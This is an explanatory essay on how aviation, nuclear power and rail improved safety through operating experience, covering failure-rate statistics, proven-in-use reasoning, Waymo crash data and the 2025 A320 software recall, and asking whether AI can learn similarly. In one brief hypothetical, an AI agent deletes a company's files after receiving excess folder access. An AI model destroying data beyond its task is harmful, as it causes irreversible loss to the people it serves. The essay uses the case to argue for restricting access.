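# How aviation, nuclear power and rail became safer through operating experience, and whether AI can do the same

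## What operating experience is and why stable designs matter to it

Operating experience is the record of a system in real use, including its failures and the much longer periods without them. Engineers use it to estimate how often a type of machine will fail, and to learn why one machine failed so that they can change the others. Aviation, nuclear power and rail have done both for decades, and all three have become much safer.

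On commercial flights worldwide, the risk of death fell from one in every 350,000 passenger boardings in 1968–1977 to one in every 13.7 million in 2018–2022, according to a study reported by MIT News. At US nuclear plants, "significant events" fell from almost 2.5 per plant in 1985 to 0.1 in 2007, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Fact Sheet on Plant Safety Performance After the TMI-2 Accident* (TMI-2 is the Three Mile Island reactor whose core partly melted in 1979). On European railways, fatal collisions and derailments have become rarer per kilometre that trains run. These figures aren't suitable for ranking the industries, because the aviation figure counts deaths, while most of the nuclear events hurt no one.

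### The basic terms, using one airliner

The Airbus A320 is a good example for defining the terms, because there are many of them and they have flown for a long time. It entered service in 1988, according to Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026). Boeing's annual *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) treats the A320 and its shorter and longer versions (the A318, A319 and A321) as one type, and lists the later "neo" version, which has new engines, separately.

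A design's **fleet** is all the copies of it in service, whichever airlines own them. A fleet can include old aircraft, such as two from the A320 family on Boeing's accident list for 2025 that had been flying for 24 and 26 years.

**Exposure** is the amount of use over which someone counts failures. For aircraft it could be hours, miles or flights. Boeing uses departures, because accidents correlate more closely with departures than with flight-hours or the number of aircraft. Landing takes up about 1% of a typical 90-minute flight, according to Boeing, but accounted for 35% of fatal accidents between 2016 and 2025. Cruising takes up 57% of the flight and accounted for 10%, so an extra landing adds much more risk than an extra hour of cruising. Nuclear engineers count reactor-years and railways count train-kilometres. The nearest unit for AI is probably the task, a much looser unit, since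 a task can be a one-line question or a week of programming.

A **failure rate** is the number of failures divided by exposure, measured here in departures. Boeing records 32 hull losses for the older A320 family, 14 of them fatal. A hull loss is an accident that destroys an aircraft or causes damage that is never repaired. The rate is 0.17 hull losses per million departures, which implies roughly 190 million departures.

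An **accident** is an event that causes serious harm or loss. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for air travel, defines it as requiring a death, a serious injury, major damage or a missing aircraft. Three of the 36 accidents Boeing counted in 2025 involved the older A320 family, and they have little in common apart from meeting that definition. A cabin fire destroyed an A321 parked in Busan. Jet blast from an A319 in California seriously injured someone on the ground. One person was seriously injured when an A320 cruising over the United States responded to an instruction from its collision-avoidance system.

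An **incident**, broadly, is any unwanted event worth recording, whether or not it did harm. In aviation rules, the word covers only events that fall short of an accident. A "serious incident" is one in which an accident nearly happened. *Important Definitions Taken from ICAO Annex 13*, a page from Malta's air accident investigators, BAAI, says the difference between a serious incident and an accident "lies only in the result".

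A **precursor** is an incident that could have become an accident if at least one more thing had gone wrong. Without the injury, the A320's manoeuvre would not have been on Boeing's list, but it would still have been a possible precursor of a mid-air collision. Precursors are worth collecting because they are far more common than disasters and tend to happen before them. *Improving the International System for Operating Experience Feedback* (2008), from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), says that precursors would nearly always precede a serious accident at a nuclear plant.

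All of these counts involve judgement about what to include. In June 2025 a Boeing 787 crashed shortly after takeoff and killed 260 people. Investigators had not settled the cause by the time Airbus and Boeing published their accident statistics, so both companies left the crash out, and Boeing's table still shows the 787 with no hull losses. Airbus gives a rate of 0.09 fatal accidents per million flights for 2025, from three accidents in 35.2 million flights. Including the 787 crash would have raised the rate to 0.11. Leaving out crashes whose cause is unsettled is defensible, because the statistics are meant to sort accidents by cause, but readers need to know about such exclusions to interpret a failure rate.

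### Three things that experience can improve

A failure can teach people about the machine, how they operate it, or the rules and organisations around it. Airbus describes the history of airline safety in roughly that order. The industry first focused on the aircraft. In the 1970s it turned to human factors, which led to Crew Resource Management, a way of training crews to share work and catch each other's mistakes. From the 1990s it added organisational factors, such as formal company systems for identifying risks before they cause an accident.

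People can learn several kinds of lesson from one accident. In 1995 the crew of an American Airlines Boeing 757 approaching Cali, Colombia, meant to steer by a radio beacon called Rozo. The pilot typed "R" into the flight management system, the computer that guides the aircraft along its route. But "R" was the computer's code for a different beacon, near Bogotá, and the aircraft turned toward the mountains. In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*, Nancy Leveson (2004) lists seven explanations for how the crew's plan led to the wrong turn, each of which would logically account for it on its own.

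Some of those explanations concern the design. The computer did not show the pilot that the first beacon on its list was not the nearest. Others concern operation. The captain entered the beacon without the usual check by the other pilot, and the airline had not warned its crews about duplicate codes. Some concern the wider system, since no single worldwide standard covered the companies that supplied electronic navigation data.

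Suppose the airline had replaced its 757s the following year with an aircraft that had an entirely different computer. A correction to the old display would have been lost unless the new manufacturer copied it. The habit of having a second pilot check each entry would have survived, and so would a worldwide standard for navigation data. Of the three kinds of improvement, only design improvements depend directly on the design staying the same.

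Some safety measures depend directly on a particular design. A procedure written around one switch is useless once the switch is gone, and a rule can stay in force after the thing it regulates has disappeared. But many measures don't depend on the design in this way. After Three Mile Island, the NRC stationed at least two of its own inspectors at every plant site, and inspectors can inspect any kind of reactor.

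### Why a stable design makes experience worth more

*The Aviation Paradox* (Downer, 2017) gives the fullest account of how design stability and learning fit together. John Downer, a social scientist at the University of Bristol, starts by asking why airliners turn out to be about as reliable as regulators predict. Tests and calculations should not be good enough to show that a new airliner will be as reliable as regulators demand, because a test only resembles real life in the respects that the testers thought to copy, and they can't be sure they thought of everything.

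Downer's answer is that the aviation industry leans on its past far more than on its tests. It works something like this:

- Large numbers of similar aircraft fly for years, which brings out rare combinations of circumstances that no test included.
- Investigators trace each failure to its cause, and manufacturers refine the design.
- Manufacturers leave the rest of the design largely alone, so that each refinement keeps its value and the next one adds to it.

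Prediction works in much the same way. As Downer interprets it, the US regulator looks at how earlier aircraft performed, judges that the changes will do no harm, and assumes that the new aircraft will perform about as well. Like an insurer's, its prediction rests more on past records than on physical theory.

Downer's most important claim for AI is that the lessons from operating experience tend to be highly specific, so many of them become irrelevant when designs change. One example is how metal fatigues between certain arrangements of rivets, given a particular manufacturing flaw and damp, salty air. A manufacturer that stops using those rivets no longer needs that knowledge.

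Downer accepts that some lessons apply across designs. After the Fukushima disaster of 2011, for example, nobody is likely to design a reactor of any type with all its backup generators underground. But the paper doesn't give a count of how many lessons are general, like the one about generators, and how many are specific to a design, like the one about rivets. The proportion matters because if nearly all lessons are like the rivets, an industry loses most of what it knows about its machines when it changes their design.

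Stable designs can still change. The A320 began a new generation of airliners with fly-by-wire controls, in which electronic signals replace mechanical links between the pilot and the control surfaces. Downer does not treat the technology as untried, because airliner manufacturers adopted it only after decades of experience with it in military aircraft.

### An early version of the worry

The concern that technology changes faster than people gain experience with it predates today's AI. Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, opened her 2004 paper with a list of changes that were straining traditional safety engineering, starting with the fast pace of technological change. She wrote that lessons engineers had learned over centuries about preventing accidents "may be lost or become ineffective" when new technologies replace older ones. New technology also introduces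 hazards that nobody has yet thought to look for.

As evidence, she wrote that early in the twentieth century it took about 30 years on average to turn a basic technical discovery into a commercial product. By the time she was writing, it took two or three years, and the product might be obsolete in five. *Engineering a Safer World* (Leveson, 2011) includes the same comparison under the heading "Reduced ability to learn from experience".

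That heading is stronger than the text beneath it, which is mainly about having too little time to test products before release. The book says that learning from past accidents is still an important part of safety engineering. Neither version of the list includes a measurement of how many lessons were lost, so the passage is more a well-informed warning than a finding.

Leveson's own historical example gives a little more reason for hope. High-pressure steam engines spread in the first half of the nineteenth century, and their boilers kept exploding. Safety devices did not help much, because engineers did not understand what went on inside a boiler. Accident rates dropped quickly only once they did, well after the middle of the century. A long run of explosions was not enough by itself, but an explanation of why boilers burst is useful even to somebody building a different boiler.

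### The argument about AI

An **AI model** is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from training rather than from rules written for each situation. In training, the developer adjusts a vast number of numerical settings until the program responds well to large amounts of example material. A **model update** is a small change to a model already in service, like a modification to aircraft already flying. A **model generation** is a newly trained model that replaces an earlier one from the same developer, as an airline might replace one type of aircraft with another. An **agent** is a model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a computer's command line, so that it can carry out a task in many steps instead of only answering a question. A **safeguard** is a protection outside the model, such as a filter that blocks certain requests, a limit on which files an agent can open, or a monitor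 that alerts a person.

The argument that AI cannot learn from its failures as aviation did goes like this:

1. Learning from operating experience needs repeated use of similar systems.
2. Developers replace AI models quickly, often within months.
3. Successive models behave differently from one another.
4. So data about incidents with earlier models loses its relevance.

If Downer is right that experience with older airliners is useful because newer ones are similar to them, an industry that replaces its product every few months has given up much of that advantage.

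Still, rapid replacement is less of an obstacle than it may seem, because a heavily used model can build up a large operating record in a short time. The older A320 family needed decades to reach 190 million departures. An AI model that handled ten million tasks a day would reach 190 million tasks in 19 days. However, a task is not equivalent to a flight, and a precise failure rate for one model is not a failure rate for its replacement.

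"Similar" and "differently" are also matters of degree, and how much similarity is enough depends on how the data will be used. A failure rate from one model can be applied to the next only if the two are very alike. An old incident can be used to test a new model with much less similarity, as long as the new model could plausibly face the same situation. The result is useful even if the new model handles the situation well.

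The argument's biggest gap is that its premises are about models, which correspond to the design in the aviation examples, while its conclusion covers all incident data. Suppose an agent deletes a company's files, and the investigation finds that an administrator had given it access to folders it didn't need. Even if the next model never makes that mistake, the advice to restrict access will be just as good. To cover such lessons, the argument would need another premise, that the ways people deploy AI, and the rules and organisations around it, change as fast as the models do.

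## How much use it takes to establish a failure rate

A design with no accidents may be very safe or just new, so engineers need to calculate how much trouble-free use would support a given failure rate. Rates as low as those of modern airliners require tens of millions of trouble-free flights, and the calculation only works if the design and the way people use it stay much the same throughout.

### The rule of three

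The usual starting point is the **Poisson model**, which applies to events that are rare, that don't set each other off, and that are as likely at one time as at another. If a system fails at an average rate of r per flight, then n flights will produce rn failures on average, and the chance of exactly k failures is

e^(−rn) × (rn)^k / k!

For no failures at all, this shrinks to e^(−rn), where e is about 2.718.

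Suppose a new airliner has flown n times without a fatal accident. Its accident rate might be very low, or it might be higher and the airliner has been lucky. By convention, statisticians rule out any rate that would give a clean record less than a 5% chance. If the accident rate is r per flight, the chance of no accidents in n flights is about e^(−rn), which equals 0.05 when rn ≈ 3, or r ≈ 3/n. So after n uses without a failure, they can be 95% confident that the failure rate is no higher than about 3/n. This is called the **rule of three**.

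Airbus put the rate for 2025 at 0.09 fatal accidents per million flights. To show that a new type of jet is no worse than that, airlines would have to fly it about 33 million times (3 ÷ 0.09) without a fatal accident. Airbus counted 35.2 million flights by the world's jets that year, so this would take about eleven months even if every jet were the new type. A single fatal accident would raise the requirement to about 53 million flights.

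The 0.09 is quite uncertain because it comes from only three accidents. The Poisson model gives a 95% range for the underlying rate of roughly 0.02 to 0.25 per million. Airbus's decision to leave out the 787 crash changed the figure little compared with the width of that range.

### When past use counts as evidence

Software failures can be treated as chance events, even though most software does exactly the same thing whenever it gets the same inputs in the same state. Schäbe and Braband (2015), in *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments*, explain that the chance comes from outside the program. A fault is in the program from the first day but has no effect until a particular combination of inputs arrives. If a program has many such faults, and inputs trigger each of them rarely and independently of the others, the total number of failures comes close to the Poisson model, even if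 no single fault follows it.

A **proven-in-use argument** is a claim that a component is safe because it has run long enough without dangerous failure. Schäbe and Braband work for a testing company and a maker of railway signalling, which both have reasons to want such arguments to succeed, but their conditions are strict:

- The components must be similar to one another, and they must work in similar surroundings that are typical of the intended use and don't change significantly.
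- People must be able to observe every failure, and must record it.
- They must also record all the time in use, including when a unit goes out of service.

As they point out, any good statistical sample has to meet these conditions. For fast-changing technology, the most important consequence is that a component with a bug fixed usually counts as a different component. Although a fix should make the product safer, the Poisson calculation needs a constant failure rate, and the fix is meant to change that rate. The fix may also introduce a new fault, and the hours that the old version ran did not test the new code. Some calculations can carry part of the evidence from an old system to a new one, but they need further assumptions.

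Complete records are hard to get. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) studied a monitor that decides whether to let a self-driving car continue or to intervene. The monitor can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a real danger. They found that if the log records only that the monitor failed, but not how, assessors can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even when they try to use the data cautiously.

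AI models usually get enough use to estimate a failure rate. They can respond differently to the same request, but this isn't a problem in itself, because Schäbe and Braband allow for random numbers inside the software and treat them like random inputs from outside. It is harder to keep the conditions of use steady. People change what they ask a model to do as they learn what it can manage, and someone who finds a way to make it misbehave can repeat the trick and tell others, so failures may arrive in clusters. Wrong answers, unlike airliner crashes, can also go unnoticed for a long time.

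### The Therac-25 calculation

Schäbe and Braband apply their conditions to the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in at least six incidents between 1985 and 1987. They ask what its makers could have claimed on 2 June 1985, the day before the first incident.

There were 11 machines. Nobody had published detailed figures for their use, so Schäbe and Braband assume 20 machine-years in total, with 250 working days a year and 20 patients a day, which makes 100,000 treatments. They assume that half of these came before the first incident and generously count each treatment as an hour of operation, which gives 50,000 hours without an overdose. An international standard requires six times as many, 300,000 hours without a dangerous failure, before anyone can claim "safety integrity level 1", the lowest of its four grades.

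The rule of three leads to the same conclusion. After 50,000 treatments without an overdose, anyone could have concluded only that the overdose rate was probably below 6 per 100,000. On the same assumptions, the next 50,000 treatments included six overdoses, a rate of 12 per 100,000.

Perhaps the early patients were lucky, but one of the faults suggests another explanation. It caused an overdose only if the operator typed an unusual sequence of keys within eight seconds, and operators needed practice to type that fast. So the machine probably became more dangerous as its users became more skilled, although the software fault had been there all along. The invented treatment numbers are too rough to prove that the rate rose. Still, the fault shows why the conditions of use, including how fast operators type, have to stay steady for past use to establish a failure rate. Moving software into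 a different machine can change those conditions more abruptly, as happened when the Ariane 5 rocket reused software from Ariane 4.

### Reliability growth

Manufacturers don't usually leave a product alone for long enough to meet these conditions. They find a fault, fix it and carry on, and the failure rate falls as they do so. This is **reliability growth**, and engineers often describe it with a simple power law:

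expected failures by time t = a × t^b

The failure rate at time t is a × b × t^(b−1), where the constant a sets the scale and b describes the trend. If b is 1, failures keep arriving at a steady rate, and if b is below 1, they become rarer. James Duane of General Electric proposed this pattern in the 1960s. Larry Crow, working at a US Army agency called AMSAA, later turned it into a Poisson model with a changing rate, so it is known as the Duane or Crow-AMSAA model.

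Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, published test data that can serve as an example. Engineers were testing a military-style command and control system and fixing faults as they went. The 40th failure came after 6,380 units of running time and the 130th after 74,364. A power law through those two points has

b = ln(130/40) ÷ ln(74,364/6,380) ≈ 0.48

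The average time to the next failure is then t divided by the product of b and the number of failures so far. That comes to 332 units after the 40th failure and 1,192 after the 130th. Littlewood and Strigini used a different growth model and got 289 and 1,054, which are close enough to suggest that the pattern doesn't depend on one formula.

Almost twelve times as much running had therefore made the program between three and four times as reliable. If the trend continued, making it ten times as reliable would take about 84 times as much running. Littlewood and Strigini consistently saw these diminishing returns in their own work. Their explanation is that faults that cause frequent failures show up first, so engineers remove them first. The remaining faults are harder to find, and removing each one helps less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about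 once in 5,000 years of running.

The power law assumes that future repairs will work about as well, on average, as past ones. It doesn't allow for a single repair that makes the system much worse. Littlewood and Strigini object that most growth models either treat every repair as perfect or average out the setbacks. They consider this unacceptable for safety-critical software, because there is no limit to how much harm a bad repair can do. They see no way to gain confidence in a repair except to run the software for a long time afterwards without a failure. They also cite evidence that some large programs eventually stop becoming more reliable, because the next fix is as likely to do harm as good. An AI developer who retrains a model to remove one fault changes numerical settings that affect much of its other behaviour, so the assumption needs more justification for AI than for a program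 in which someone corrects one line.

### The limit on what testing can show

For critical airliner systems, engineers most often quote a target of less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini don't consider this excessive. If a thousand aircraft flew for thirty years each, a system that just met the target would have about a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe somewhere in the fleet, and an airliner has many such systems.

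But the target is far beyond what testing can confirm. Littlewood and Strigini approach the problem with Bayesian statistics, which treats a probability as a degree of belief and calculates how evidence should change it. They start with an observer who has no prior opinion about the software. If it runs for t hours without failing, the observer should believe that its chance of running for at least another t hours is

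t ÷ (t + t) = 1/2

An observer would have to watch a billion hours of operation without a failure to have even odds that the next billion would also be free of failures. A single machine would take about 114,000 years to run that long.

Observers normally have prior opinions, and good ones may help. For example, a manufacturer might have used the same careful methods on earlier products. Under a similar assumption of initial ignorance, a method that has succeeded n times out of n has a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) of succeeding next time. Eight successes out of eight give 90%, which would be impressive in most fields but leaves a one-in-ten chance that the new product falls short.

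That remaining doubt can account for most of the risk. Strigini (2025) imagined in a workshop talk that 90% of newly certified airliner models have an accident in at most one flight in ten million, while the other 10% have one in every hundred flights. Someone who boards a new model without knowing which kind it is faces about a one in a thousand risk of an accident, nearly all of it from the chance that the model is among the worse 10%. The numbers are illustrative, but serious misjudgements do happen. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, give the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant as examples.

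### Building confidence in stages

Yet regulators approve new airliners, and most of them are safe. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014) offer an explanation in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*. Two of the three also wrote the 1993 paper, so their explanation refines the limit more than it rebuts it. When a new type enters service, a regulator needs only enough confidence for the first six months or so, while few aircraft are flying. If those months go well, they become evidence for the next six months and a larger fleet. The regulator therefore doesn't need to know on the first day that the type will fly safely for its whole life, which may mean a hundred million flights or more.

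Their calculation begins with p, the probability that the software has no dangerous fault at all. If it does have one, it fails on each flight with some unknown probability q. The chance of n flights without a failure is then

p + (1 − p) × (1 − q)^n

The first term doesn't shrink as n grows, because software with no dangerous faults can fly forever without causing an accident. This makes a strong claim possible with so little flying.

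Suppose assessors are 90% sure that there is no such fault, and the aircraft then makes 1,000 flights without a software failure. Whatever the value of q, the chance that the next 1,000 flights will also be free of failures is at least 97%. For the next 9,000 flights it is about 93%. The observer with no prior opinion would put those chances at 50% and 10% after seeing the same flights. The difference comes entirely from what the assessors believed beforehand.

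The argument therefore depends on the 90% being right, and that figure has to come from engineering standards, reviews and analysis. Rushby and colleagues proposed experiments to find out what value certifiers could defend. The argument also assumes that later flights use the same software as the earlier ones. Whatever the exact numbers, growing in stages helps because if the assessors were wrong, they find out while few people are exposed. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) turns this into a policy of limiting the use of a new system at first and expanding it as safe operation accumulates.

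### Self-driving cars and the 275 million miles

Self-driving cars are a useful test of these ideas because they rely heavily on machine learning, get frequent software updates, and have now driven enough miles to produce meaningful statistics.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show that they are no worse than human drivers. Human drivers in the United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. By the rule of three, self-driving cars would have to cover 3 ÷ 1.09 × 100 million miles, or about 275 million, without a death. A hundred cars driving nonstop at an average of 25 miles per hour would take twelve and a half years to do this. Google's test fleet had covered 1.3 million miles at the time.

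Answering other questions takes much more driving. All the figures below use 95% confidence, and the last row also requires an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real.

| What the driving has to show | Deaths | Reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| No worse than human drivers, assuming no failures at all | 275 million miles | 3.9 million miles |
| The true rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million miles |
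| 20% better than human drivers | 11 billion miles | 161 million miles |

The robotaxi company Waymo has nearly reached the most famous of these numbers. Waymo says its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel by the end of June 2026.

This doesn't establish that they cause fewer deaths. The 275 million miles are enough only if they include no deaths. Waymo doesn't report fatal crashes separately, and says it hasn't yet driven enough for a statistically significant comparison. The American death rate also includes freeways, which Waymo's crash comparison leaves out.

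It also doesn't refute Kalra and Paddock, who asked whether developers could demonstrate safety by test-driving the cars before offering them to the public. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 discussion on an engineers' mailing list, Strigini (2025) compared this with certifying an airliner. Statistics can show in retrospect that most types were safe, but the regulator has to decide in advance about one particular type. Waymo accumulated most of its miles after the decision to offer its cars to the public, with paying passengers and other road users exposed to whatever risk there was.

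A large improvement is easier to detect than a small one, so Waymo may not need the 11 billion miles. If its cars' death rate were 80% below the national rate, about 580 million miles would give it a good chance of showing that they were safer than human drivers. At its pace in early 2026, that is less than two more years of driving.

### What the record shows about injuries

The evidence on injuries is already strong. Waymo's cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. That is about 183 crashes, where human drivers would have had about 1,024. About 3 of Waymo's crashes caused serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had about 58 such crashes. Waymo counts these crashes no matter who was at fault.

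The human figure for all injuries is partly an estimate, because people don't report every crash to the police. Waymo raises it to account for the 32% of injury crashes that go unreported, according to a federal estimate. Without that adjustment, the reduction would still be about 74%. Waymo doesn't adjust the human figure for serious injuries in this way. Waymo also weights the human figures towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most.

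Waymo has an obvious interest in the result, so independent analysis is useful. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) describes a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which US insurers fund. The researchers used federal crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and counted only crashes that a reasonable person would probably have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer of these crashes per mile than human drivers, and 81% fewer injury crashes. They had 76% fewer police-reportable crashes in Phoenix and 35% fewer in San Francisco, but 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

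IIHS could work out a crash rate only for Waymo, because no other company publishes its driverless mileage and the law doesn't require them to. Without the mileage, a count of crashes is almost useless for establishing a failure rate, which is why Schäbe and Braband insist on records of both use and failure.

The researchers also acknowledged that driverless cars often travel empty, so there are fewer people inside to injure (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Waymo replies that airbags go off in empty cars too, and crashes in which an airbag deployed in any vehicle were also down by 82%. This is a fairly convincing answer, at least to the suggestion that empty seats explain most of the difference.

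### Pooling miles from different versions

All these totals mix many versions of the software. Under Schäbe and Braband's rule, each release would usually count as a different component and start again from zero. In the mailing-list discussion, Koopman (2025, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*) likewise objected that every software update could invalidate the earlier experience, as could every change in the cars' operating conditions. He guessed that updates might be weekly. Strigini agreed that it is normally wrong to assume the system stays the same. He still finds the calculation useful as a best case, because a claim that fails even when all the old miles count in full must be far too optimistic.

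Waymo defends pooling miles across versions on the grounds that smaller groups of miles give less statistical power, and that researchers have long pooled data on other technology, for example by combining several manufacturers' automatic brakes. Pooling is reasonable for estimating how Waymo's service has affected injuries so far, however many versions did the driving. The same record shows that the current version is equally safe only if that version performs at least about as well as the average of its predecessors. Waymo judges this by evaluating each new release separately before putting it on the road, rather than by relying on the pooled record. It then uses the crash record to check that process.

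Neither Waymo's published comparison nor the IIHS results separate crash rates by software or hardware version. The nearest substitute is to compare different periods, and here the record looks steady:

- An early analysis of 7.1 million miles found 80% fewer injury crashes, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026).
- IIHS found 81% fewer over 50 million miles. By IIHS's mileage figures, about four-fifths of those miles came from 2024 alone.
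- Waymo's 82% covers 271.3 million miles, of which about 100 million came from the first half of 2026.

This isn't a clean comparison, because the methods differ and the periods overlap. Waymo's own totals allow a closer one. Waymo (2026) also reported an 82% reduction for the period up to the end of March 2026, when the total was just over 220 million miles. Subtracting the March figures from the June figures implies a reduction of very roughly 80% to 85% for the latest three months alone, assuming the streets were about equally risky. That result would be hard to get if the newest software were much worse than the old. But one bad release that was on the road for a week could easily go unnoticed in three months of data.

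Waymo could now do better than this. Its cars were covering about 4 million miles a week in the spring of 2026. If a single release were as good as the average, fewer than 2 million miles would probably be enough to show that it has fewer injury crashes than human drivers, so low statistical power is no longer a good reason to avoid that comparison. Comparing a release with earlier ones takes more miles. Detecting a doubling of the injury-crash rate would take about 12 million miles, or three weeks of the whole fleet's driving. Detecting a 20% increase would take around 250 million miles, nearly as many as in the entire record, and Waymo would surely have replaced the release by then.

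Such comparisons need logs that identify the software version. Salako and Muhammad describe a possible log that records each decision of a safety monitor with the software version, the type of road, the weather and the car's speed. Assessors could then restrict a claim to, say, one version in dry daytime traffic at certain speeds. The evidence would match that claim much more closely, but it would come from fewer miles.

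### Freeways as a new environment

Waymo's injury figures apply to ordinary city streets. The company has driven only limited distances on freeways and excludes them from its comparison with human drivers, for whom freeways account for 22% of police-reported crashes, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. Hundreds of millions of miles on other roads don't establish a freeway crash rate.

Waymo plans to report freeways separately once it has driven enough on them for a statistical comparison. The record also includes too little driving in snow for such a comparison, because none of the cities it covers gets much snow.

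A problem in a new environment can also become visible long before there is enough data to establish a failure rate. Suppose a driverless car with an excellent record on city streets drove into a freeway lane that was closed for roadworks, and nobody was hurt. A regulator would learn that the car could mishandle an ordinary freeway situation, even though the event would not count as an injury crash or show that the car was more dangerous than a human driver on freeways.

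## How one aircraft's failure becomes a repair to the whole fleet

In aviation, a single event can lead to changes on thousands of aircraft, even though one event is rarely enough to establish a failure rate. Someone records the event, investigators look for its cause, and engineers work out whether other aircraft could fail in the same way. If so, a regulator orders a repair, and airlines report back when they have made it. Most of these steps are much easier when the aircraft share a design.

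The recall of about 6,000 Airbus A320-family aircraft in November 2025 is a useful example for AI because the suspected fault was in a software version, not a mechanical part.

### The flight that led to the recall

On 30 October 2025, JetBlue Flight 1230 was cruising from Cancún to Newark in smooth air when its nose dropped without a command from the pilots. The autopilot corrected the movement after four or five seconds, according to *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, a notice from the BEA, France's accident investigators. The aircraft lost only about 100 feet, but the movement injured 18 passengers and four flight attendants. The crew diverted to Tampa and landed safely.

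The 22 injuries and the damage were all minor. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US accidents, therefore classed the event as an incident rather than an accident, according to NTSB Reports (2025), an independent website that reproduces the board's findings. A count of A320 accidents would leave out this flight, even though it led to an emergency recall that Dawn's *Airbus says most of its recalled 6,000 A320 jets now modified* (2025) described as probably the broadest in Airbus' history.

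### Recording and reporting

JetBlue's technicians traced the movement to one of the aircraft's two elevator aileron computers (ELACs), which help control pitch and roll, according to AirlineGeeks' *A320's Sudden Descent Linked to Faulty Computer* (2025). The airline named the faulty computer in a report to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, according to AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025, inflight upset causes injuries*. Such reports are more useful when many aircraft carry the same part, because the regulator can connect the failure to any trouble a second airline has with it.

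Airlines also look for trouble before anything fails. Higgins's *Flying Is Safe Thanks to Data and Cooperation* describes how analysts study recorder data from ordinary flights. They might notice that approaches to one runway are becoming too fast or badly aligned, and deal with the problem before it causes a landing accident. Such comparisons are simplest when the aircraft record the same measurements and normally behave alike.

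Recorders miss some errors, such as an instruction that two pilots misunderstood but corrected in time. Aviation relies on people to report these mistakes themselves, and they are more willing to if the report is anonymous and they won't be punished. In 1974 a United Airlines crew approaching Washington descended too early and narrowly missed a hill. United warned its own pilots, but about six weeks later a TWA crew made a similar descent and hit the hill, killing all 92 people on board. NASA has run a confidential reporting system since 1976, partly because of that crash.

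Protected reporting probably made little difference in JetBlue's case, since nobody could have hidden 22 injuries. Such reporting is the part of the process that depends least on a stable design, because a warning about a confusing runway approach is useful to the crew of any aircraft that flies it.

### Investigating the cause

The NTSB can recommend changes but can't order them, so it doesn't have to defend its own past decisions about what was safe to fly. It still needs help from companies that have their own decisions to defend. Thales, which built the ELACs, examined them in France with NTSB investigators present. Airbus, Thales and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) acted as advisers. JetBlue, the FAA and the pilots' union also took part.

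Airbus engineers assessed the design of the flight controls and found a possible weakness in the ELAC software. On 28 November, Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation could corrupt data the flight controls need.

*Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* (Daniels, 2026) explains how a software version can be to blame when radiation affects hardware. A single high-energy particle can flip a bit in a computer's memory or processor, turning a 0 into a 1 or the reverse. Airliners don't use radiation-resistant chips, which are bigger, heavier and slower. Instead, several computers do the same calculation and outvote one that gets it wrong. Software can also protect critical data by keeping three copies, so that two good copies can correct a bad one. Daniels helped write software that did this for the landing gear of the Airbus A380.

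A new version that left out some of these protections could make the same computer more vulnerable. Daniels suspects that this happened with L104, the version on the JetBlue aircraft, perhaps because it added a function that the other computers didn't check. But Daniels says this is a guess. The official cause was also unsettled months later, in July 2026, when EASA still described the computer's malfunction as only a "possible contributing factor".

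### Estimating the risk to other aircraft

If the JetBlue computer had only been damaged, replacing it would have been enough, but a flaw in the software's design would be in every copy. Before issuing its order, the FAA had to decide whether the danger was likely to exist or develop on other aircraft "of the same type design" (FAA, *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes*, 2026).

The regulators described the worst case, in which the elevators could move without a command and overload the aircraft's structure, but they didn't publish a probability. One event isn't much to base a probability on, but the size of the fleet makes even a rare fault worrying. If 6,000 aircraft each make five flights a day, the fleet makes 30,000 flights a day, and a fault that affected one flight in a million would occur about once a month.

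Airbus also had to work out which aircraft with L104 were at risk. Its notice to airlines, *Alert Operators Transmission A27N022-25* (2025), covered all the newer "neo" aircraft with L104. It covered older aircraft with L104 only if they also had upturned wingtips called sharklets or a particular setting of a function that reduces the load on the wings. Engineers therefore needed to know the exact combination of software and equipment on each aircraft.

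Industry sources told Dawn that Airbus did not know in real time which aircraft had which software, because airlines' reports reached it late. The alert did not list serial numbers, and airlines struggled at first to tell how many of their aircraft it covered. A Finnair passenger described a delay on the tarmac while staff checked whether the alert covered the plane. Over the following day, several airlines lowered their estimates of how many aircraft were affected.

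### Ordering the repair

An airworthiness directive is a legal order to correct a danger in a type of aircraft, and nobody may fly an aircraft that doesn't comply. EASA's *Emergency Airworthiness Directive 2025-0268-E* (2025), issued the same day as Airbus' alert, required airlines to replace or modify the affected computers before the next flight after 23:59 UTC on 29 November. Airlines could fly an aircraft up to three times without passengers to reach a place where the work could be done. The FAA issued its own order the same day, and both regulators skipped the usual public consultation.

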